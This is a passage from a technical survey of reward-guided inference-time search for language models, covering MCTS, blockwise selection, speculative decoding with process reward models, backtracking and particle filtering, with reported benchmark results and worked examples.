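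3. *Evaluation.* Score the new steps with the PRM. Some versions first continue the solution to its end.
4. *Backup.* Update the average score and the visit count of every branch on the path.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the best complete solution in the tree. A common rule for selection, called PUCT, chooses the branch a from node s with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

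Here Q is the branch's average score so far, P is a prior weight, such as the base model's probability for the step, and c sets how much the search explores. N(s) and N(s,a) count visits to the node and the branch. Suppose c = 1 and two branches each have a prior of 0.5. One has an average score of 0.7 after eight visits, and the other has 0.6 after one visit. Their totals are 0.87 and 1.35, so the search returns to the less-visited branch even though its average is lower.

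Snell and colleagues regard lookahead as MCTS without exploration. They argue that exploration mainly helps a program learn a value function, which a trained PRM already provides. That argument is weaker when the PRM makes mistakes, because exploration also brings the search back to paths with misleading early scores.

In experiments by Kim, Lee and colleagues, MCTS was slightly more accurate than beam search with eight beams and generated fewer tokens. Each pass through the tree depends on the results of earlier ones, so a single search is slow and its running time is hard to predict. On a busy server, though, the slowest 1% of requests finished 1.64 times faster with MCTS, because beam search occupied so much of the hardware.

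Kim, Lee and colleagues also stop a search when no path can reach the score required of a final solution. With the product or minimum of step scores, a path's score cannot rise as the path grows, so they can stop once every path in the tree is below the required score. This condition stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, so they relaxed it to ignore branches whose first step scored poorly.

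### How far selection moves the base model

Blockwise selection has no λ, so its strength depends on K and the block length. Best-of-K moves the output distribution away from the base model's by at most

$$\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

nats of KL divergence. Blockwise selection makes a best-of-K choice for every block, so Mudgal and colleagues multiply this bound by the number of blocks. For a response of 256 tokens:

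| K | Block length | Blocks | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 (best-of-4) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 16 | 32 | 8 | 14.7 |

Halving the block length doubles the bound, while quadrupling K roughly triples it. The actual divergence can be much smaller, since choosing among four candidates changes nothing if the base model writes the same step each time.

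### Early evidence from Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues tested blockwise selection with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. They plotted reward against KL divergence, using the upper bounds above for blockwise selection and best-of-K.

The first task was to write longer replies in Reddit conversations. Length is a convenient reward because a program can measure it exactly. With a scorer trained by CD-Q, the Bellman method, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. The scorer trained by regression on final rewards, as in FUDGE, did much worse. Its length predictions were noisier, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect that this caused the worse results.

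The second task was to make replies more helpful and harmless, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. With either scorer, blockwise selection did substantially better than the base model, whereas tokenwise guidance had helped little. But it didn't match best-of-K, likely in part because best-of-K used the original reward model, which was more accurate than the prefix scorers. On a third task, summarizing Reddit posts, blockwise selection with CD-Q beat IPO, a fine-tuning method, but again fell short of best-of-K.

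Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. Mudgal and colleagues corrected this by adding a length penalty to the score, which required no retraining but reduced the improvement in quality.

They also varied the block length on the helpfulness task. Shorter blocks generally gave less improvement for the same divergence, possibly because a few more tokens reveal little about the final quality, so much of the divergence comes from selecting on noise. They did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would have disappeared.

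### Checking less often

Steps in a mathematical solution can also be too short to be worth scoring one by one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that over two steps, a small PRM's score changed by less than 1% of its range more than half the time. Their algorithm, VG-Search, selects among paths once every g steps. After each selection, the surviving paths grow by g − 1 steps without branching or scoring, and then each branches into several candidates for the next step. When g = 1, VG-Search is the same as beam search.

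For a 12-step solution with four beams and four branches per beam, the base model writes 192 steps at g = 1, and the PRM scores all of them. At g = 3, the base model writes 96 steps and the PRM scores 64.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer reached about 88% accuracy at g = 3. At g = 1, it reached 87.5% with about four times as much computation. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B did best with a check at every step. Chen and colleagues then used a separate set of 250 problems to choose g for each difficulty level and budget. With 64 generations per problem, this method reached 90.1% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for beam search, and used about half the computation.

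The effect of difficulty is less clear. Harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more on AIME problems, or that the PRM's step scores are less reliable on them.

### Handing weak steps to a larger model

All of these searches respond to a poor step by sampling more from the same model. Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding (RSD), by Liao and colleagues, gives the step to a larger model instead. It uses two frozen language models and a PRM:

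1. A small draft model writes one step.
2. The PRM gives the step a score r between 0 and 1.
3. If r is at least 0.7, the program keeps the step.
4. Otherwise, the program discards it and the larger model writes a replacement, which goes into the solution without a score.
5. Repeat until the solution ends.

Ordinary speculative decoding preserves the larger model's output distribution exactly, but RSD gives up that guarantee. A correct step can stay even if the larger model would rarely have written it. With P_draft and P_large as the two models' distributions over the next step y, the result is the mixture

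$$P(y) = \omega(y)\,P_{\text{draft}}(y) + \nu\,P_{\text{large}}(y)$$

where ω is 1 for steps that pass the threshold and 0 for the rest, and ν is the probability that a draft step fails. Liao and colleagues prove that for a given limit on ν, which determines how often the larger model runs, a hard threshold yields the highest expected PRM score. It also worked best in practice among the rules they tried, and accepting steps at random worked worst.

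The table shows average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter PRM on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and general technical knowledge. The leading models of 2026 have largely solved several of them, including GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Draft and larger model | Larger model alone | Speculative decoding | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 65.3% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 72.7% |
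| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 59.9% | 59.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | 41.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |

The differences in accuracy are small, so the main benefit of RSD is that it uses less computation. On MATH-500, the pair of models with 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 88.0%, compared with 85.6% for the larger model alone, and used nearly 4.4 times less computation. With the smallest Qwen2.5-Math pair, the draft model handled 48% of MATH-500 problems without the larger model. This share fell from 84% at the easiest level to 19% at the hardest, so RSD uses the larger model more often on harder problems.

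Liao and colleagues also report that RSD scored 82.6% on MATH-500, compared with 78.2% for beam search. This is weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because the beam search used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while RSD could also use a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 83.2% alone.

RSD did less well on general instructions. Liao and colleagues had no PRM for these, so they scored each step with an outcome reward model. RSD's responses beat a reference model's 18.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the draft model and 24.5% for the larger model.

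The 0.7 threshold can also be too low. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, tested RSD with the same Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a different PRM and 16 draft candidates per step. RSD accepted 97% of the steps, so the larger model was rarely used. Drafting 16 candidates probably contributed, since the best of 16 is more likely to pass a threshold than a single draft. RSD averaged 48.5% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.0% for stepwise selection with the small model alone and 52.6% with the larger one. Geuter and colleagues also note that RSD's guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that the expected score is no lower than the draft model's.

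Their alternative adjusts each draft step's score by the two models' probabilities for it:

$$\tilde r = r + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P_{\text{large}}(y)}{P_{\text{draft}}(y)}$$

With β = 20, a step's score drops by 0.12 if the larger model considers it ten times less likely than the draft model does. The program samples one of the candidates, favouring those with high adjusted scores, and calls the larger model if the chosen candidate's score is 0.5 or less. With 16 candidates, accuracy rose to 51.1%. Each step took 0.88 seconds, compared with 1.14 for the larger model alone, but the solutions had more steps, so the time for a whole solution fell by a much smaller proportion, from about 13.5 seconds to 12.2.

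### Searching plans and their execution separately

Beam search spends the same number of samples on every step, however easy the step is. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes methods that narrow the beam as the search proceeds or move samples to steps where errors are more likely. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) combines this idea with a division of each step into a plan and its execution. In the bakery problem, a plan might be "find how many rolls are left for the bags", and its execution "72 − 40 = 32". The method, called DREAM, works as follows:

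1. Sample several plans for the next step, score them and keep the best.
2. Sample several executions of each remaining plan, score them and keep the best.
3. Repeat until the solution ends.

Suppose half of all plans are good and half of all executions of a good plan are correct. A search that samples each plan together with its execution needs four pairs on average to find a good plan with a correct execution. With a perfect scorer, a search that finds a good plan before sampling executions needs only two plans and two executions on average.

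DREAM can also stop sampling early once enough candidates score above a high threshold, or draw extra samples if none reaches a lower one. Its scorers learn from hard labels based on five rollouts per plan or execution.

In tests with base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, DREAM generally reached higher accuracy than beam search for the same number of generated tokens. Adjusting the number of samples raised accuracy by about 2% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, but often made little difference on MATH. About 80% of steps on GSM8K triggered early stopping, compared with about 5% on MATH, where few steps were easy enough to free up samples for other steps.

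Much of DREAM's accuracy depends on a large scorer. The main experiments used one with 32 billion parameters, at least four times the size of the models it guided. Counting generated tokens does not capture the compute needed to run it. Replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter scorer lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.6% to 65.6% at the largest budget, still above the 51.4% reached by majority voting. On GSM8K, the two scorers did equally well at that budget.

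For programming tasks, DREAM scores plans with a reward model but judges their execution by the share of visible tests the program passes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and about 1,000 tokens per problem, it was about 10% more accurate than CodeTree, the tree search it builds on. Tests check execution more directly than a learned score can, although a program can pass the visible tests and still fail others.

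## Sampling with particles and with backtracking

Blockwise selection and beam search keep whichever candidates score highest. Sampling methods instead aim to draw each complete response y with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\tau(y)$$

where π_base(y) is the probability that the base model writes y, and τ(y) is its reward or an increasing function of it. If τ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target contains only the base model's correct responses, in their original proportions. Setting τ to e^{λr} gives the target that Q♯ uses.

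The main argument for sampling is that learned scores contain errors. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) argues that searching for the highest score tends to end at responses that the reward model overrates, whereas sampling can still select responses with slightly lower scores.

Keeping only the highest-scoring paths can fail even if every value is exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the base model writes random strings of zeros and ones. If the strings have 20 digits, those that begin with 1 earn a reward of 1/512. Those that begin with 0 earn 1 if their last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/1024. Unless beam search keeps more than 512 paths, it drops every string that begins with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling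 in proportion to value begins with 0 a third of the time, and the later values then lead it to a reward of 1. In other cases, beam search earns more than sampling.

### How scoring errors build up

If the values are exact, tokenwise guidance by Bayes' rule already samples from the target. But exact values are intractable in practice, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes, so programs use learned values. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors in the learned values add up over a long response.

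In their first example, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. In the target, a and b are therefore equally likely at every position. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overrates any prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. Tokenwise guidance then chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 when ε = 0.1.

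| Length | Average number of a's in the target | With guidance | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 200 | 210 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In this example, it grows roughly as ε times the square root of the length until it approaches 1. Every string is still correct, so the error distorts the mix of responses without lowering accuracy.

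The second example is a score that arrives one step late. The base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, but in the target distribution 73% of the digits are ones. The scorer gives each prefix the value of that prefix without its last digit. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it is the same whether the next digit is 0 or 1, so tokenwise guidance has no effect and only half the digits are ones. A scorer for the bakery problem would have a similar fault if its score dropped only on the line after the incorrect "32 ÷ 4 = 6 bags".

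Rohatgi and colleagues prove that these errors do not grow with length if the scores are the exact values for some other reward, because guidance then samples correctly from a slightly wrong target. There is no particular reason to expect a scorer trained by regression on rollouts to meet this condition.

### Erasing the last step

The late score still shows whether the last digit was a good choice, but a method that only moves forward can't use that information. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), an algorithm that can erase its last step and try again.

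VGB treats all possible prefixes as a tree and takes a random walk on it. From a prefix x with score V̂(x), it chooses among the following moves in proportion to their weights:

- Add token z, with weight p(z)V̂(xz), where xz is the prefix with z appended.
- Erase the last token, with weight V̂(x).

The first weight is the one tokenwise guidance uses, so the only change is the option to go back. In the version the proofs cover, the walk also stays in place half the time, which ensures that it settles into a stable long-run distribution.

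In the late-score example, the walk erases a 0 in 65% of cases and a 1 in only 41%. Both digits enter the string equally often, but 1s are more likely to stay.

Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes cancel because each score affects moves in both directions. If the scorer overrates a prefix by a factor of two, the weights for entering it from the shorter prefix and for going back both double. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between x and xz equally often in each direction, in proportion to π_base(xz)V̂(xz). A complete response has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to π_base(y)τ(y) if the program scores complete responses with their exact reward. The scores of unfinished prefixes therefore affect how long the walk takes to settle, but not the relative frequencies of complete responses.

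The disadvantage of backtracking is that it takes many more moves. With exact values, the weights for all possible next tokens add up to V(x), which is also the weight for going back. The walk is therefore as likely to retreat as to advance, and it takes H² moves on average to first reach length H. A 400-token response takes an average of 160,000 moves, compared with 400 for ordinary decoding. If each move adds or erases a whole step instead of a token, an 18-step solution takes an average of 324 moves.

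The main guarantee assumes that the exact reward of every complete response is available and that every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. After a number of moves proportional to H²(1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, the complete responses follow the target distribution as closely as the user chooses. The walk may stop partway through a response, so obtaining a complete one can take about H³ moves, though a known modification reduces this to about H². The first assumption fits code generation, where a computer can test the output, better than it fits mathematics problems with unknown answers.

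A second theorem does not assume exact rewards and requires the scores to be accurate only on average. It gives a weaker guarantee, that most of the target's responses are sampled with probability not too far below their probability under the target. The number of moves in this guarantee grows as H⁵. The average must also be taken over responses from the target, whereas training on rollouts makes scores accurate on average over the base model's text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that average accuracy over the base model's text is not enough for any sampling method unless the errors are exponentially small.

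### Tests of backtracking

The experiments use a simpler version of VGB that stops at the first complete response. This saves time but can bias the output, so the guarantees no longer apply exactly.

The largest test used strings of balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then had it complete an unusual opening of 16 round brackets. They trained value scorers on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method.

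| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Tokenwise guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Blockwise selection, 4 candidates of one token | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Blockwise selection, 8 candidates of one token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was much more accurate than tokenwise guidance and just as varied, but it took 23 times as many steps. Blockwise selection could match VGB's accuracy only by producing the same few completions repeatedly. Adding momentum to VGB, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps. However, with momentum, the positions of the brackets matched the target no more closely than they did with tokenwise guidance.

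Sampling from the base model until a correct response appears gives exactly the right distribution, so VGB is useful only if it takes less computation. On 12 openings that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time, VGB took fewer steps than repeated sampling in ten cases, and fewer than half as many in the best case. It also matched the target distribution better than tokenwise guidance on all 12.

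In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a short Python function, using either VGB or tokenwise guidance. Both methods used an exact check at the end, so every test case was valid. The experiment compared how closely each method's mix of test cases resembled the base model's own valid ones. VGB's error on the lengths of the lists in the test cases was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for tokenwise guidance, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct test cases.

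In this task, the scorer's input was the base model's hidden states, averaged over the response so far. When Rohatgi and colleagues gave it only the latest token's hidden state, VGB lost its accuracy advantage. None of these experiments involved mathematical reasoning or a PRM trained on step labels.

### Particle filtering

Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of partial responses (the particles) and never backtracks. After each step, it randomly copies some particles and drops others, with higher-scoring particles more likely to be copied. Statisticians developed the method for problems such as tracking a moving object from noisy measurements.

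With four particles, one round works as follows:

1. *Extend.* The base model adds one step to each particle.
2. *Score.* The PRM scores each longer particle.
3. *Weight.* The program divides each new score by the particle's previous score.
4. *Resample.* The program draws four particles in proportion to the weights. It can draw the same one more than once.

The division prevents double counting, since earlier rounds have already favoured particles with high previous scores. In the first round, all four particles start from the prompt, so dividing by its score makes no difference. These are the first steps and invented scores from the beam search example:

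| Particle | Newest step | Score | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| B | 6 × 12 ÷ 4 = 18 bags. | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| C | Let x be the number of bags, so 4x + 40 = 6 × 12. | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| D | 6 + 12 = 18 rolls. | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Beam search with two paths dropped C, which would have led to the right answer. Here C survives 73% of the time. Suppose the four draws are A, A, B and C. The next round might then look like this:

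| Particle | Newest step | Score | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 72 − 40 = 32 rolls, which fill 6 bags. | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| A2 | 72 − 40 = 22 rolls left. | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| B1 | 18 × 3 = 54 dollars. | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| C1 | 4x = 32, so x = 8. | 0.95 | 1.36 | 0.46 |

C1 is now the most likely to be duplicated. When all the particles have finished, the program can return one at random, which approximates a draw from the target distribution. For questions with a single right answer, it usually returns the highest-scoring particle, so the last stage is the same as in best-of-n.

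Puri and colleagues used a variant that converts the current scores to weights and applies a softmax. They tested it on four models with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer and a budget of 64 samples. They compared particle filtering with DVTS, which searches several separate subtrees in parallel, but did not run ordinary beam search. DVTS had beaten beam search in earlier work at budgets above 16. The leading models of 2026 have largely solved both benchmarks.

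| Base model and benchmark | One answer | Best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH-500 | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
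| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2024 | 16.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 23.3% |

Particle filtering did best in every row. Its lead over DVTS on MATH-500 is large for the Llama models and about two points for the Qwen models. On AIME, the lead is one or two problems. With a budget of eight, particle filtering matched DVTS at a budget of 32 for the smaller Llama model and 128 for the larger one. If the program reuses the computation for shared prefixes, generating the particles takes about as much compute as generating the same number of independent answers. The PRM takes additional compute, and it is about seven times the size of the smallest model it guides.

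Puri and colleagues also tested different ways to allocate the budget, using the smallest model on 100 MATH-500 problems. Running the filter several times, with one particle carried over between runs, was not clearly better than running it once with more particles. Splitting the budget into independent groups of 16 particles worked better than using one large group.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared particle filtering with 32 particles to best-of-32 on each MATH-500 problem separately, because a method can do well on average and still do harm on some problems. They ran each method 100 times per problem with a small Qwen2.5 model. Particle filtering was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, and the same was true on AIME 2024 and 2025.

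### How many particles are needed

Golowich and colleagues prove that with N particles and H steps, the total variation distance from the target is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\,(1+\chi^2)}{N}}$$

Here C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step, and χ² measures how far the scorer's errors distort the distribution over prefixes. The filter needs four times as many particles to keep the same bound when the response is twice as long. Because the particles can run in parallel, the elapsed time grows only in proportion to H, while VGB needs at least H² sequential moves.

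The bound does not reach zero even with exact scores, because the particles compete for places in the next round. Even then, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as the square root of H. Golowich and colleagues remove this problem by accepting or rejecting each extension independently until the population is full again. With a single particle, their version reduces to tokenwise guidance.

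No such change can remove the limit imposed by imperfect scores. If every score may be wrong by a constant factor, any method that selects particles without looking at later scores needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as log H / log log H. This rate is slow, and no known method achieves it. The result suggests that scoring possible continuations before resampling could help.

### When early scores wipe out diversity

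Random selection protects lower-scoring particles only if the scores are reasonably close. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that PRMs are often overconfident early in a solution, before there is much evidence about how it will end. On 128 MATH-500 problems, they compared PRM scores after 1,000 tokens with success rates from rollouts and found the scores consistently too high. If one particle gets a very high early score, its copies can fill the whole population.

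The usual measure of diversity is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the chance of drawing particle i. Four equally likely particles have an ESS of 4. In the first bakery round it is 3.2, and if one particle had a chance of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it would be 1.06. On AIME 2025, runs with a higher ESS tended to be more accurate, although this correlation does not establish the cause.

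Entropic Particle Filtering, the remedy that Giannone and colleagues propose, flattens the resampling probabilities when diversity is low. It divides the scores by a temperature before the softmax:

$$\text{temperature} = \frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps. The rule applies only in the first half of the steps, and only if the ESS is at most half the number of particles. Suppose there are 32 particles, the ESS is 4 and the solution is a tenth of the way to its maximum length. The temperature is then 7.2, and a particle that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 1.9 times as likely.

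The method also replaces independent draws with systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly. A particle with at least one expected copy then always survives, as C would in the bakery example.

With optional one-step lookahead, the program generates a trial next step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and then discards the step. The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles and over five runs, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

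| Base model and exam | Best-of-n | Beam search | Particle filtering | Entropic | Entropic with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 11.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 21.0% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B, AIME 2024 | 6.0% | – | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 18.8% | – | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 3.6% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 7.3% | – |
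| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.8% | 16.2% | 19.8% | 25.1% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B, AIME 2025 | 15.8% | – | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 18.4% | – | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

Flattening helped in six of the eight rows and hurt slightly in the other two. Lookahead added between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but it requires the base model to write an extra step for every particle. The gains were smaller on easier benchmarks. For example, accuracy with Qwen2.5 7B on 128 MATH-500 problems rose from 70.3% to 71.1%, a difference of one problem.

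Giannone and colleagues list a limitation of their method: its advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows. Their AIME results suggest the opposite for the budgets they tested. In all eight rows, the method compares better with ordinary particle filtering when the average gives more weight to large budgets than when it favours small ones. This may be because a population of two or four particles has little diversity to preserve.

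More extreme scores can also improve accuracy. Golowich and colleagues sharpened a PRM's scores and measured the effect on ten MATH-500 problems. The distribution over prefixes often moved further from the target, which should make sampling worse according to their theorem, but accuracy often rose. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions. Losing some correct solutions does little harm when a problem needs only one. The two findings are compatible if scores are less reliable early in a solution than later, which is how the entropic method treats them.

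### Rewriting weak blocks

Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, combine particles with a limited form of backtracking. Their decoder runs 16 particles and extends each one by a block of 512 tokens for mathematics or 64 for code. It resamples only when the ESS falls below a threshold. Resampling creates duplicates, and the decoder tries to replace the last block of any duplicate with a low reward:

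1. The base model writes an alternative block.
2. The base model continues both versions twice.
3. The program estimates from the continuations how promising each version is.
4. The program accepts the alternative with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two estimates and on the base model's probabilities for the two blocks.

The fourth step is a Metropolis–Hastings update, a standard way to change a sample without changing the distribution it comes from. The program always accepts the new block if the ratio, adjusted for the base probabilities, is at least 1, and accepts it half the time if the adjusted ratio is 0.5. Each duplicate gets two attempts.

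The decoder also raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, so it samples the particles at a temperature of 0.25. This alone accounts for part of the improvement, as the second column shows. The benchmarks are MATH-500 and the hardest part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Base model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Particle filtering | Full decoder |
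|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 36.2% | 36.6% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.4% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GPQA | 33.3% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 42.4% |

The comparison in the last two columns is the most informative, because both methods use the same scorers, number of particles and block length. The full decoder scored between 2.6 and 8.8 points higher than ordinary particle filtering. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit lookahead for the gain, but ordinary particle filtering lacked both the lookahead and the rewriting, so the experiment can't separate their effects. On GPQA with DeepSeek-Math, lowering the temperature did slightly better than the full decoder.

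The gains were larger on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 78.7% with particle filtering to 87.8% with the full decoder. The reward here came mainly from running unit tests on the unfinished code, so the result provides little evidence about learned step scores.

The full decoder kept improving with a larger budget. On 82 of the programming problems, it reached 94% using about 144,000 tokens per problem, while particle filtering levelled off at about 73%. Best-of-n also levelled off at about 73%, but it selected the response with the highest probability under the base model, without using the tests. Its result is therefore a poor measure of how much particles and rewriting add when both methods have the same reward.

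## When step scores mislead the search

Choosing the highest-scoring step favours steps whose scores are too high, and this bias gets worse as the number of candidates grows. It occurs even in a single choice, so it is separate from the errors that build up over many tokens in tokenwise sampling.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose every candidate step has a true value of 0.50, and the scorer's errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. The errors average zero, so the scorer is right on average about any one candidate. It is not right on average about the winner:

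| Candidates | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | Expected top score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If the true values differ, choosing by score still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.10, about half of the winner's lead over the average is error. With 32 candidates, the winner has an average score of 0.79 and an average true value of 0.65.

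If the reward model's errors are Gaussian with the same variance for every candidate, the highest-scoring step looks better than it is on average, but adding candidates doesn't make the chosen step worse on average. Adding candidates does harm when the steps with the very highest scores tend to be worse than those scored just below them.

### How wide a beam can usefully be

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on beam width from the same effect. They consider a pool of n candidates in which one is correct and the rest are equally wrong. The correct one's true value is higher by Δ, and every score has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The largest error among the wrong candidates is roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which exceeds Δ once the pool is larger than

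$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

In their version of beam search, each of k paths branches into k candidates, giving a pool of k². The largest useful width is therefore the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 23.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 |

A modest improvement in the scorer greatly expands the useful candidate pool, so Dalal and colleagues advise improving the scorer before widening the beam.

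The limit on pool size is conservative because the square-root formula overstates the largest error in small pools, real pools often contain several correct candidates, and a beam can keep the correct path without ranking it first. Dalal and colleagues' model doesn't imply that search does harm beyond the limit, although they expect it to. For example, when Δ equals σ, the limit is below three candidates. In a pool of 16, the one correct candidate would still get the top score 26% of the time, while a random pick would be correct 6% of the time.

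One experiment tested two scorers at beam widths of 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer was the base model's own perplexity, which is low for text the model predicts well. The other was a process reward model (PRM) with 7 billion parameters from the Math-Shepherd project.

| Base model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
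|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4, and the weakest gained the most. With perplexity, a wider beam did not change Qwen's accuracy and lowered that of the other two, although the standard errors at width 4 were around three points. The drop probably occurs because perplexity systematically gives better scores to some kinds of wrong text, such as fluent but mistaken arguments. Independent scoring errors should not push accuracy below that of a single sample.

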